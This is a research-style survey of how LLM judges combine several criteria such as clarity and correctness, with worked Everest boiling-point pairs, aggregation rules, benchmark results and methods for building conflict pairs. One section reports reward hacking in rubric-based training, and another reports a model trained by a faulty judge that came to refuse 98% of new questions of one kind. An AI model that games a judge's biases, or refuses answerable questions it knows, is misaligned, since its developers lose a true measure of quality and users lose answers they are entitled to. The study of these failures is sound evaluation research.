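# Testing whether LLM evaluators weigh several criteria as instructed or decide on one

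## What it means for a language model to judge by several criteria

An LLM evaluator, or judge, is a large language model prompted to assess text, most often text from another model. The prompt usually names several qualities, such as correctness, clarity and completeness, and asks for one overall result. Researchers adopted the method as a cheaper substitute for human raters. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that the early studies validated it mainly by showing that a judge's scores correlate with human ones. Such correlation is poor evidence of whether the judge weighs the qualities as its prompt directs.

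Suppose a user asks at what temperature water boils on the summit of Mount Everest, and why. One answer reads, "Water boils when its vapour pressure equals the pressure of the surrounding air. On the summit of Everest the air pressure is about a third of its value at sea level. Water therefore boils there at about 85 °C." The other reads, "About 70 °C, the air up there having only something like a third of its sea-level pressure, and boiling being what happens once the water's vapour pressure gets up to that of the air, which it then does sooner." The first answer is easier to follow, but its temperature is about fifteen degrees too high. The second is correct but clumsily worded. A judge has to compare them on clarity and correctness and name the better one.

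Most people would want the 70 °C answer to win, but whether it should depends on what the prompt asks for. Each quality the prompt names is a criterion. A component score is the judge's rating on a single criterion, and the verdict is its overall score or choice of winner. The instructed rule is the stated way of getting from the criteria to the verdict. A secondary criterion is one that the prompt lists later or weights less, but that should still decide some cases. The Everest answers form a conflict pair because each is better than the other on at least one criterion.

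### How judges report, and who uses the result

A judge can score one answer at a time or compare two. When it scores them separately, the answer with the higher score wins the Everest pair, and a judge that often gives eights may leave the two tied. A judge that compares sees both answers and may catch the error simply because 85 and 70 cannot both be right, but its verdict can depend on which answer comes first. Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark of 500 difficult prompts, therefore has its judge compare each pair twice with the answers swapped, as *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) describes.

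In the simplest output format, the judge gives a verdict without scoring each criterion. The prompt in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and requires an explanation followed by A, B or a tie. It assigns no weights, so even a judge that followed the prompt perfectly would have to choose its own. The comparison prompt in *J-Zero* (2026) is more specific. For questions that call for an explanation, it puts "factual accuracy first; then completeness, clarity, structure", and it does not allow ties.

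A longer format asks for component scores and then a verdict in the same output. A sample prompt in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) has the judge rate both answers from 1 to 5 on accuracy, completeness, clarity and conciseness, then name the winner in a separate field. Nothing in this format ties the winner to the scores, although it looks more accountable than a bare verdict. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) reports how much of the variation in judges' verdicts can be explained by their own component scores, even allowing for nonlinear effects and interactions between criteria. The share ranged from 0.10 for DeepSeek-R1-32B to 0.74 for GPT-4o-mini. Noise in the verdicts would also lower the share, but at 0.10 the component scores explain very little of what the judge decided.

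In the remaining format, the judge returns only component scores, and ordinary code combines them. In the set-up that *Grad2Reward* (2026) describes, the judge answers true or false for a criterion, and an answer that satisfies the criterion earns its weight as a reward. Other systems score each answer on every criterion and compare the weighted sums, a design that *CriterAlign* (2026) contrasts with its own. The code applies exactly the weights the programmer set, but one criterion may still influence the score on another. For example, a judge that likes the prose of the 85 °C answer may also raise its correctness score (the halo effect).

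Leaderboards use these kinds of verdicts to rank models. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes GDPval-AA v2.1, which covers 220 knowledge-work tasks and ranks models by a judge panel's pairwise comparisons. If the judges give correctness no weight, the ranking rewards polish. The company's AA-Briefcase benchmark guards against this by judging the criteria separately. For this benchmark, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists pass-or-fail checks on instructions, evidence and conclusions, one comparison for analytical quality, and another for presentation.

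Developers also use verdicts as training rewards, and there the errors feed back into the model. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the judge's score as a sum,

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \varepsilon,$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the quality the developer wants, $B$ is the judge's combined biases and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Reward hacking, in this notation, is training that pushes up $B$ in place of $r_{\text{true}}$. It does not take an exotic failure. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives the case of an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France, places it in Asia, and still collects full reward, because no criterion in the machine-written rubric covered the mistake.

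*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) suggests that how far such an error spreads depends on whether the judge accepts a wrong answer or rejects a correct one. When the judge rewarded a wrong answer, the trained model memorised it for that question only. Rejecting correct answers did wider damage. When a judge rejected eleven of twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states, the model learned to refuse 98% of new questions of that kind, although it still knew most of the answers.

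Finally, a system can write several drafts and let a judge pick the one the user sees. A judge that ignores correctness would pick the 85 °C answer whenever it was among the drafts. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026), which concerns judges of AI agents, argues that this error, giving credit to a failure that reads well, matters more for safe use than the judge's overall agreement rate.

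### Three meanings of "anchoring on the first criterion"

Suppose the prompt lists clarity before correctness and asks for the clarity score first, and the judge picks the 85 °C answer. "Anchoring on the first criterion" can mean three different faults, and this verdict is consistent with all of them.

The judge may give the most weight to whichever criterion the prompt names first. If so, swapping the two criteria in the prompt should change the verdict. This is not always a fault, because a reader might reasonably take the order of an unweighted list as a hint about priority, and the *J-Zero* prompt makes the order an explicit instruction.

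The first score a judge writes may also influence the later ones. A language model produces text piece by piece, each piece depending on what is already there, so a 9 for clarity is part of the input when the model scores correctness. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-4 rate news summaries for coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance, in that order and in one output. Its consistency scores correlated at 0.979 with the coherence scores it had just written, compared with 0.315 for human raters. A general impression that affects every score could also produce such a correlation, but another of their experiments tested the effect of order more directly. When they moved coherence from first to last place in GPT-3.5-Turbo's output, the correlation between its coherence scores and expert ratings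 fell from 0.400 to 0.368. The effect is real but modest, and the model has long been superseded. More recent judges may well separate the criteria better. The two that *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) examined separated the same four criteria about as sharply as experts did, and far more sharply than crowd workers.

The term "anchoring" also has a related use that can cause confusion. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) studies what happens when a previous judge's score from an earlier round of revision stays in the prompt. The judge again sees a number before it scores, but that number comes from outside the current evaluation and has nothing to do with which criterion goes first.

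The last possibility is salience, where the judge goes by whichever criterion stands out, regardless of order. The polish of the 85 °C answer is visible in every sentence, but its error is in a single number that the judge has to check. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) asked judges for an overall preference and for preferences on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness. Across a panel of four judges, the overall score had a correlation of 0.999 with style, 0.881 with correctness and 0.114 with conciseness. The correlation with correctness is also high, and because the criteria overlap, these figures can't show which of them determined the overall score.

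Feuer and colleagues got stronger evidence by altering one model's answers. Changing a salient fact in each answer lowered the model's score by 13%, while rewriting the answers in a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. The gap is very wide, even considering that sarcasm runs through a whole answer and a changed fact takes up only a few words. It helps to explain why a fine-tuned model with only 8 billion parameters ranked above GPT-4 on the leaderboard they studied. They attribute the ranking to that model's verbose, didactic and blandly polite style.

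### Why agreement with people does not settle it

Counting how often a judge matches human verdicts on a few hundred ordinary pairs of answers reveals little about whether it weighs several criteria, because in most such pairs the better answer is better on every criterion. Someone who knows why water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain tends to explain it well and to get the number right. On such pairs, a judge that weighs both criteria, a judge that uses only the first one listed and a judge that responds only to polish all pick the same winner.

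HelpSteer is a dataset in which people scored model answers on several qualities. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) counted how often two of those qualities favoured different answers, leaving out ties. Helpfulness and correctness did so in 2.7% of pairs, and helpfulness and coherence in 6.7%. A judge that looked only at correctness would therefore agree with people choosing by helpfulness on 97.3% of these pairs. In a test set of 500 pairs, about 14 would separate that judge from a perfect one, and careless labelling could easily hide a difference that small.

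Other combinations of criteria conflict more often. In *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found some conflict in 11.86% of HelpSteer pairs when they considered three qualities and in 17.94% when they considered five. In BeaverTails, a dataset of safety-related questions, helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted in 53.83% of pairs. Ordinary data can therefore show something about how a judge weighs helpfulness against harmlessness, but little about how it weighs correctness against closely related criteria.

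Some of that agreement between criteria may come from the raters. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), the successor dataset, human scores for correctness correlate at 0.943 with scores for overall helpfulness. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found nearly the same figure in a sample of 90 answers and noted that the correctness criterion is worded as a fact check. Correct answers may also tend to be more helpful, or raters who liked an answer may have scored its correctness generously. Matching these labels therefore shows only that a judge shares the raters' general impression of an answer.

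In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used rules based only on the surface features of answers to reproduce between 55% and 67% of the labels in five public datasets, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a standard test for judges. They then gave seven judges scientific claims with small edits. The judges seemed reliable when the edit left the right verdict unchanged, keeping their verdict in 94.5% of cases, but when the edit changed the right verdict, they changed theirs only 31.9% of the time.

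Researchers have to search for pairs that reveal differences between judges. *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for judges of answers about images, began with 3,538 pairs and kept 425 after removing, among others, those on which three strong judges agreed unanimously. Of the 425, 315 contained a conflict between criteria. The strongest commercial judges of the time got every criterion right on only 32.78% of the open-ended items. Getting every criterion right is a severe standard. With a little over three criteria per item and independent errors, a judge that was right about 72% of the time on each criterion would get that score.

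### Weighing reasons and stopping at one

A compensatory rule, such as a weighted sum, lets enough strength on one criterion make up for weakness on another. A lexicographic rule decides by the top criterion and uses the next one only to break ties, much as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when the first letters match. Suppose correctness matters most under both rules, and the error in the Everest pair shrinks from fifteen degrees to two. A compensatory judge may now prefer the better-written answer, while a lexicographic judge that detects the error still picks the clumsy one.

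The classic one-reason rule comes from psychology. In *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) asked how a person might guess which of two German cities is larger. Under their "Take The Best" algorithm, a person who recognises only one of the cities chooses it. A person who recognises both checks clues in order of reliability and chooses a city at the first clue that favours one over the other. If no clue does, the person guesses. One clue is whether a city has a football team in the top league. When only one of the two cities has a team, that city is larger 87% of the time. The rule is noncompensatory because no combination of later clues can overturn the first one that favours a city.

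Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared Take The Best with five rules that combine all the clues, including multiple regression, on the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. Take The Best matched or beat all five in accuracy. A published reply, *Rationality the Fast and Frugal Way*, disputes what this shows about people, arguing that other algorithms are at least as plausible psychologically and that frugal rules succeed only where they approximate rational ones. Still, the simulation shows that a rule that stops at one reason can be as accurate as a rule that weighs them all, so an LLM judge's accuracy on ordinary cases does not reveal which kind of rule it uses.

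A judge that decides on one criterion can do harm. Take The Best is accurate because it consults the clues in order of reliability, but a judge that goes by list position or polish has no such ordering. Training also changes the answers being judged. A model rewarded by a judge that favours polish will drift towards answers like the 85 °C one, so conflict pairs that were rare in the original data become common.

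A judge that decides on one criterion can still be following its instructions. The *J-Zero* instruction is to put factual accuracy first, so a judge that picks the 70 °C answer on accuracy alone follows it, provided that the judge uses clarity to decide when both answers are factually accurate.

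## Stating the rule the judge is supposed to follow

We can test whether a judge follows its instructions only if they determine the right verdict. If the instruction is "Consider clarity and correctness" and one answer is clearer while the other is more correct, the judge could pick either and still have followed the instruction.

Many prompts in use list several criteria without stating how to weigh them. The prompts in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, ask which answer is better on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness and safety, and then which is better overall. Arena-Hard's default prompt tells the judge to consider whether the answers are helpful, relevant and concise, then how creative they are, then what they leave out, but it doesn't rank these criteria by importance.

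*Behind Aggregate Scores* compared that prompt with one that puts correctness first and states that a more helpful but less correct answer should get the lower rating. GPT-4.1 judged the same pairs under both prompts. The outcome (win, loss or tie) differed on 26.9% of pairs, but most of that was noise, since rerunning either prompt changed about 20% of outcomes. Some of the remaining 6.7 percentage points may come from other edits, because the correctness-first prompt also drops an instruction to write a reference answer before judging. That prompt also calls safety a "constraint" without explaining what should happen to a correct answer that is unsafe. *JudgeProfile* (2026) recommends that people who train or evaluate judges state both the priorities among attributes and how to settle conflicts.

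A prompt can also leave open what a criterion means. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's proposed rubric for detecting political bias in ChatGPT. The rubric relies on terms such as "legitimate viewpoints", which political traditions understand differently, so the judge has to choose a reading. Correctness is less contentious, but a prompt for the Everest question should still make clear whether correctness covers only the temperature or also the explanation.

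### Four ways to combine criteria

Let $a_k$ and $b_k$ be the component scores of answers A and B on criterion $k$, and let $x_k = a_k - b_k$ be A's lead on that criterion, so $x_k$ is negative when B is better.

Under a weighted sum, A wins if

$$\sum_k w_k x_k > 0,$$

and B wins if the sum is negative. The weights $w_k$ are not negative and add up to 1. They mean little without the scales. If clarity moves from a 1–5 scale to a 1–10 scale and the weights stay the same, its pull more than doubles. Giving every criterion the same weight is also a choice, and sometimes a bad one. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, describe a case in which an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France loses to a wrong answer with a heading and a friendly closing. The minor criteria together outweigh the one that matters.

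Under a lexicographic rule with correctness first, A wins if

$$x_{\text{corr}} > 0, \quad\text{or}\quad x_{\text{corr}} = 0 \ \text{ and } \ x_{\text{clar}} > 0.$$

The prompt has to define a tie, because if the judge scores correctness out of 100, exact ties are rare and clarity hardly ever decides. On a coarse scale, a lexicographic rule can pick the same winner on every pair as a weighted sum that heavily favors correctness. With whole-number scores from 1 to 5, this happens at any correctness weight above 0.8 and below 1, because a lead in correctness is at least 1 point and a lead in clarity is at most 4.

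A pass/fail requirement sets a minimum $\tau$ for correctness and lets the other criteria decide only among answers that reach it:

$$S(A) = \begin{cases} s(A) & \text{if } a_{\text{corr}} \ge \tau,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $s(A)$ is A's positive score on the remaining criteria. The reward in *CARE* (2026) works like this. It multiplies an answer's ordinary rubric score by 0 or 1 for each hard requirement, so a single failure brings the total to zero and two failing answers tie.

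*When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026) tried a version that also ranks the failures. It scores each step of a model's reasoning by a weighted mean of seven qualities, unless logic or factuality falls below 0.5. Then the step gets the lower of those two scores. This formula can rank a failing step above a passing one. If the scores run from 0 to 1, a step that barely passes on logic and factuality and gets zero on the other five qualities gets at most 0.20, while a step that fails with 0.49 on both gets 0.49. This version had no measurable effect when used as a training reward.

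Some prompts let the judge choose which requirement is decisive. The prompt in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tells the judge to first identify the most important objective criterion as the "Gatekeeper", and gives examples such as word limits and valid formatting. Two judges could both follow this prompt, choose different gatekeepers and reach opposite verdicts. A prompt for a test should therefore name the decisive requirement.

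The most cautious of the four rules is strict Pareto, under which A wins only if

$$x_k \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } k, \quad\text{and}\quad x_k > 0 \ \text{ for at least one } k.$$

One answer beats the other if it scores at least as high on every criterion and higher on at least one. If all the scores are equal, the answers tie. In a conflict pair, where each answer scores higher on at least one criterion, neither wins. This rule needs no weights, but conflict pairs are the ones people most want decided.

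Putting a complete rule in the prompt does not guarantee that the judge applies it. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), the judge reads a list of weighted criteria and returns a single score, so the weighting cannot be observed. In *Graph-Structured Rubrics* (2026), Chen, Mu and colleagues warn that a model working this way may apply steps in the wrong order or enforce a cap on the score inconsistently. They also tested a change of rule while keeping the component scores the same. Replacing a flat weighted sum with a rule built from each rubric, which could include caps and vetoes, raised exact agreement with reference scores by 0.36 to 5.79 percentage points on four datasets.

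### Two pairs that tell weighing from fixing on one criterion

Suppose the prompt gives clarity a weight of 0.6 and correctness 0.4, and the judge scores both from 1 to 5. In the first pair, answer A has 5 for clarity and 2 for correctness, and answer B has 4 and 5. The weighted sums are

$$A:\ 0.6 \times 5 + 0.4 \times 2 = 3.8, \qquad B:\ 0.6 \times 4 + 0.4 \times 5 = 4.4,$$

so B should win. A judge that looks only at clarity picks A.

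In the second pair, A has 5 for clarity and 3 for correctness, and B has 3 and 4:

$$A:\ 0.6 \times 5 + 0.4 \times 3 = 4.2, \qquad B:\ 0.6 \times 3 + 0.4 \times 4 = 3.4.$$

Now A should win, and a judge that looks only at correctness picks B.

| Rule or habit | Pair 1: A (5, 2), B (4, 5) | Pair 2: A (5, 3), B (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, 0.6 clarity and 0.4 correctness | B | A |
| Clarity only | A | A |
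| Correctness only | B | B |
| Correctness at least 3, then clarity | B | A |
| Strict Pareto | no winner | no winner |

A correctness-only judge would score 100% on a test made up entirely of pairs like the first, and a clarity-only judge would score 100% on one made up of pairs like the second. With equal numbers of both, either judge would score 50%, the same as guessing. Reporting the two kinds of pair separately helps distinguish these judges from one that guesses, because each would get all of one kind right and all of the other wrong.

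A judge can pass both pairs without using the weights 0.6 and 0.4. Any clarity weight between one third and three quarters produces the same two verdicts, and so does a rule that requires at least 3 for correctness and then chooses on clarity. A third pair, (5, 2) against (1, 3), would distinguish that rule from the weighted sum. The weighted sum favours the first answer by 3.8 to 1.8, but the rule rejects it because its correctness score is only 2.

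The instructed rule may also be a poor one. If the 85 °C answer from the Everest example scores 5 for clarity and 2 for correctness, and the clumsy 70 °C answer scores 2 and 5, then weights of 0.6 for clarity and 0.4 for correctness give sums of 3.8 and 3.2. A judge that picks the wrong temperature is therefore following the rule. If that outcome is unacceptable, the rule needs different weights or a pass mark.

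### Checking whether a prompt decides the winner

Prompts often convey something about priorities without giving exact weights, for example that clarity matters at least as much as correctness. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, offer a test of whether such a prompt settles a given pair. Take the set $\mathcal{W}$ of all weights the prompt allows, and work out the smallest and largest overall lead that A can have:

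$$\left[\ \min_{w \in \mathcal{W}} \sum_k w_k x_k\ ,\ \ \max_{w \in \mathcal{W}} \sum_k w_k x_k\ \right].$$

If the whole range lies above zero, A wins whatever the weights are, and if it lies below zero, B wins. If the range touches or crosses zero, the prompt does not determine a winner.

The instruction "Consider clarity and correctness" allows any weights. Depending on the weights, A's lead ranges from −3 to 1 in the first worked pair and from −1 to 2 in the second, so the instruction doesn't determine a winner in either. Adding that clarity matters at least as much as correctness narrows the second range to between 0.5 and 2, so A wins. The first range narrows to between −1 and 1, so the winner still depends on the weights. The same instruction can therefore determine the winner of one pair but not another. With two criteria, checking the most extreme weights the instruction allows gives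 both ends of the range, and with more, a standard linear programme finds them.

The idea comes from decision analysis, where people rarely give enough information to determine a single set of weights. *Robust Ordinal Regression in case of Imprecise Evaluations* (2012) calls an option "necessarily preferred" to another if it is at least as good under every scoring function consistent with what the decision maker has revealed, and "possibly preferred" if it is at least as good under at least one of those functions. *Explaining robust additive utility models by sequences of preference swaps* (2015) describes relying on the necessary preference relation as conservative.

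Pan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a question about how to get to campus. One answer offers walking or the bus and mentions the cost, and the other recommends a single option in a few words. Each meets a different two of the four criteria. If the two criteria the first answer meets are weighted 0.35 each and the other two 0.15 each, the first answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30. Swapping the weights reverses the result. Pan and colleagues use the term "silent value completion" for naming a winner in such a case without stating the extra assumption behind it.

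### What judges do when the rule gives no winner

To measure this, Pan and colleagues built TradeoffBench from tasks simple enough for code to check, such as addition, number sequences and unit conversion. Each answer passes or fails five criteria: correctness, completeness (two supporting facts), format, concision (a word limit) and use of a required word. The benchmark has 4,200 pairs of answers from 700 tasks. In 1,345 of the pairs the criteria conflict, meaning each answer passes a criterion that the other fails. For example, in one pair about whether 66 or 11 is larger, both answers are correct, but the first is too long and the second omits a supporting fact. Another 2,566 pairs are dominance controls, in which one answer is better on some criterion and worse on none. The remaining 289 have identical results on every criterion.

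The main prompt states the strict Pareto rule. The judge must name the better answer in a dominance control, report identical results as equal, and return "underdetermined" for every conflict. The prompt forbids weights, priorities and majority voting. The judge receives only an exact list of results, such as "same, A only, same, B only, same", without the answers or the names of the criteria, so a wrong verdict cannot come from misreading an answer.

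Six open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters took this test without writing out reasoning first. All six got every dominance control and every equal pair right, but on the conflicts each sometimes picked a winner that the rule did not support.

| Judge | Winners named in 1,345 conflicts | Same answer chosen after swapping A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 119 (8.8%) | 0 |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 140 (10.4%) | 102 |
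| OLMo-Hybrid-7B | 237 (17.6%) | 62 |
| Phi-4-14B | 301 (22.4%) | 165 |
| Qwen3-8B | 345 (25.7%) | 72 |
| GLM-4-9B | 1,091 (81.1%) | 176 |

When the same models read the answers themselves, with the same rule and the same set of verdicts, they got only 44.6% to 75.3% of the dominance controls right. A wrong verdict on a conflict could then come from misreading the answers or misapplying the rule, so the exact lists are the better test of rule-following. With a more ordinary prompt, which asked only for the better answer and allowed ties, the judges picked a winner in 96.6% to 100% of a subset of 849 conflicts. They broke no rule by doing so, because that prompt didn't say how to handle conflicts.

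### Counting criteria

The last column of the table adds up to 577 cases in which a judge chose the same answer regardless of the order of the two answers. In all 577, the chosen answer won on more criteria. The judges were following a majority vote, which the prompt had expressly forbidden. A majority vote is the same as a weighted sum with equal weights, so they were using all the criteria rather than deciding on one.

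Pan and colleagues checked whether a simpler habit could explain the pattern. Always following the entry in one fixed place on the list would match at most 441 of the 577 choices. The evidence is less clear for individual models. Following the fifth entry alone would produce every stable choice by Qwen3-8B and OLMo-Hybrid-7B, and following the last entry that favours either answer would produce all of those choices and all of EXAONE's. This second rule would decide on one reason, much like Take The Best, but would run backwards through the list. The 518 conflicts in which the two answers won on equal numbers of criteria are good evidence against it, because a judge following it should have made stable choices there too, and none of the six made any.

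The stable choices make up only about a quarter of the 2,233 unsupported winners that the six judges named in the original order. Much of the rest depended on position. GLM-4-9B picked the answer labelled A in both orders of 766 pairs, and Mistral named a winner only when the answer with the majority was labelled A. The lists also hid the names of the criteria, so the judges could not favour a more salient one. A judge that counts anonymous entries might still favour correctness or polish when the criteria are named.

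### When judges reason first

Letting the judge write out its reasoning nearly eliminated the errors on exact lists. Pan and colleagues gave three models all 243 possible combinations of five results, in both orders, in three formats and with three random seeds. With reasoning on, the models got all 3,402 controls right and named an unsupported winner in 2 of 9,720 judgments on conflicts. With reasoning off, they named an unsupported winner 2,075 times. In the two errors with reasoning on, Qwen3-8B overlooked an entry, and EXAONE wrote that the criteria were split four to one but still chose the majority.

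With reasoning off, Qwen3-8B named a winner in 79% of conflicts when the results came as words in a list, but in only 8% when they came as a table with one row per criterion. A low error rate in one format is therefore weak evidence that a judge can apply the rule in other formats.

The task was harder when the judges had to read actual answers. Three reasoning models judged 200 conflict pairs under the explicit rule, each pair in both orders. Qwen3-8B named a winner in 84 of the 400 presentations and Qwen3.8-27B in 31. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol named none, and it also got all 400 control presentations right, so it was not refusing to choose every time.

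GPT-6.1-sol behaved quite differently when the prompt didn't specify the trade-offs, naming a winner in 176 of the same 400 presentations, although "underdetermined" was still an option and its own component scores showed a conflict every time. In 119 of the 176, it gave no reason for letting one set of criteria outweigh the other. Of those 119, 52 contained only component scores and a verdict, 46 described the criteria without connecting them to the choice, and 21 only stated an overall preference. When it did give a reason, the most common was that one answer won on more criteria. The prompt with the explicit rule also asked for only a verdict, so the rule may not account for the whole change.

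The verdicts again followed the number of criteria each answer won. GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 5% of presentations where each answer won on one criterion, 66% of those with a two-to-one split, and 96% of those with a four-to-one split. When one answer won on more criteria and the judge named a winner, it chose that answer all 166 times. This is better evidence for counting than the anonymous lists, because the judge knew what the criteria were and could have favoured one.

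### When the judge obeys the rule but scores differently from people

On more realistic material, judges given an explicit rule still named winners that the rule did not support. In MultiPref, a dataset of comparisons between model answers, four people rate each pair on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Pan and colleagues selected 73 pairs on which all four raters agreed about which answer, if either, was better on each criterion. In 23 of these pairs the criteria conflicted, so neither answer should win under strict Pareto. GPT-6.1-sol still named a winner in 16 of 45 valid presentations of these conflicting pairs, Qwen3-8B in 25 of 46, Qwen3.8-27B in 35 of 46 and Qwen3.5-9B in 25 of 29.

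Every one of those verdicts was consistent with the judge's own component scores, which rated one answer at least as good as the other on all three criteria and so showed no conflict between them. When GPT-6.1-sol received the human component ratings instead of making its own, it named no winner in any of 46 presentations. A halo effect could explain the lack of conflict in the judge's own scores, but so could honest disagreement with the human raters. Someone who recorded only the verdicts would have attributed all of these cases to a failure to follow the rule.

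In a separate comparison, leaving out the verdict did not bring the component scores closer to people's. GPT-6.1-sol's scores matched a human rater's 52.24% of the time when it gave only component scores and 51.65% when it also gave a verdict, averaged evenly over criteria and outcomes. The difference is well within the margin of error.

People's component ratings are not interchangeable either. In an analysis with no language model involved, Pan and colleagues applied strict Pareto to each rater's own component ratings and compared the result with that rater's overall preference. The two pointed in opposite directions in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons. When they used the average of the other three raters' component ratings instead, the figure rose to 28.8%. Substituting one other person's ratings had about the same effect, so averaging was not the cause. A judge can therefore apply the right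 rule perfectly and still disagree with a particular person more than a quarter of the time because its component scores differ from that person's.

HUMAINE, another dataset of human comparisons, shows the effect of adding a partial rule to a prompt. Its raters compared answers on task performance, communication style, interaction and trust, and also named an overall winner. Strict Pareto decided 78.0% of 30,425 comparisons. Pan and colleagues then required each criterion to have a weight between 0.20 and 0.40. Under this rule, any three criteria together outweigh the fourth, but two may not outweigh a third if the answers tie on the fourth. The rule decided another 756 comparisons, raising the share to 80.5%. Raters had named an overall winner in 723 of these, and the rule contradicted their choice in 28 (3.9%), compared with 0.9% of the decisions under strict Pareto.

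The raters sided with three criteria against one 96% of the time. Counting criteria is thus quite close to what they did, although their ratings on each criterion may partly reflect their overall preferences. The partial rule can also keep a criterion from being automatically outvoted. When trust and safety was allowed a weight of up to 0.55, it could outweigh the other three together, so the 238 comparisons in which it alone favoured the other answer became undecided again.

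Someone who cannot put numbers on the weights could give example verdicts and let a program find weights that fit. Pan and colleagues tried this with up to four examples from each of 80 MultiPref raters. For 78 of them, some set of weights fit the examples. The resulting rules made 110 decisions that strict Pareto would not have made, but they contradicted the rater in 16 of the 106 that could be checked (15.1%). A handful of examples seems too few to determine a rule for testing a judge.

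The TradeoffBench figures come mostly from small open-weight models on artificial tasks and include only one frontier judge. The conflict samples were chosen for testing, so the error rates don't show how often judges go wrong in ordinary use. Pass/fail criteria also don't record how large a difference is. In the Everest pair, an error of two degrees and one of fifteen would each count as one failure.

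More basically, strict Pareto never requires a judge to weigh anything. A judge can pass by declining to choose whenever the list contains both "A only" and "B only". The worked pairs with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 are more demanding, because the criteria conflict in both pairs, each pair has a definite winner, and no single criterion picks the right answer in both.

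## Building pairs of answers on which the criteria disagree

The worked pairs with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 consist only of component scores. Testing a judge on them requires actual answers that differ in clarity and correctness by known amounts and are otherwise alike. Taking answers from two different models rarely works, because the stronger model tends to score higher on both criteria and each model has its own style. Starting from a single answer and editing it is safer.

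### Four versions of one answer

We start with a question that has a checkable answer and write a response that is both correct and clear. The clear Everest answer, for example, becomes correct if we change 85 °C to 70 °C. We then reword the response clumsily without changing any facts, and put the same wrong temperature into a copy of each text. This gives four versions, one for each combination of correctness (right or wrong) and clarity (high or low).

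It helps to insert the error last, because a language model asked to reword an answer that already contains the error may correct it. Feuer and colleagues told their rewriting model to leave factual errors unchanged for this reason. Replacing 70 with 85 in two finished texts avoids the problem and makes both equally wrong.

The four versions form six pairs, and the judge can also receive the same text twice. The table shows the choice each of three kinds of judge would make.

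| Pair | Uses correctness only | Uses clarity only | Correctness first, clarity to break ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right but clumsy, wrong but clear | right | wrong | right |
| Right and wrong, both clear | right | no preference | right |
| Right and wrong, both clumsy | right | no preference | right |
| Clear and clumsy, both right | no preference | clear | clear |
| Clear and clumsy, both wrong | no preference | clear | clear |
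| Right and clear, wrong and clumsy | right | right | right |
| The same text twice | no preference | no preference | no preference |

Only the first row is a conflict pair. A judge that picks the clear but wrong answer either gave clarity more weight than the fifteen-degree error or missed the error. Pairs that differ only in correctness help distinguish these explanations, because the wrong answer has no advantage on any other criterion.

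Only the pairs that differ in clarity alone can separate a judge that uses clarity as a tie-breaker from one that ignores it. These pairs are easy to leave out because both texts give the same answer to the question. The pair that differs on both criteria checks that the judge has understood the task at all, and a text paired with itself reveals any preference for the first or second position. If the prompt forbids ties, a judge with no preference still has to name a winner, so each pair should go to the judge in both orders.

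The design grows quickly. Three criteria at two levels each give eight versions and 28 pairs, of which nine are conflict pairs.

### Checking the edits

Length is the first thing to hold constant, because both people and language models tend to favour longer answers. The two Everest answers happen to be 39 words each, counting "°C" as a word. Some edits inevitably change the length, since a more complete answer usually needs more words. In the experiments in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, each type of edit typically changed the length by a different amount, which made it impossible to study the size of an edit separately from its type. One remedy is to make the wrong answer longer in half of the pairs and shorter in the other half.

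An edit can also change an answer's quality on a criterion it was not meant to affect. In the Everest answers, for example, the clumsy text opens with the temperature and the clear one ends with it. A judge that favors direct answers might pick the clumsy text for that reason, and its choice would look like a preference for correctness. Putting the temperature in the same place in both texts would fix this.

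Leaks are harder to see when a language model does the rewriting. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, asked a model to change only the sentiment of a text and found that it also corrected typos. Their remedy is to rewrite twice. Write $\mathrm{Re}(y, 0)$ for a clumsy rewrite of a clear answer $y$, and $\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)$ for a clear rewrite of that clumsy text. The effect of clarity on a score $R$ is then the average of

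$$R\big(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - R\big(\mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big).$$

The comparison uses only the two rewritten texts, not the original answer. Changes the rewriter tends to make, such as fixing typos, therefore affect both texts and cancel out.

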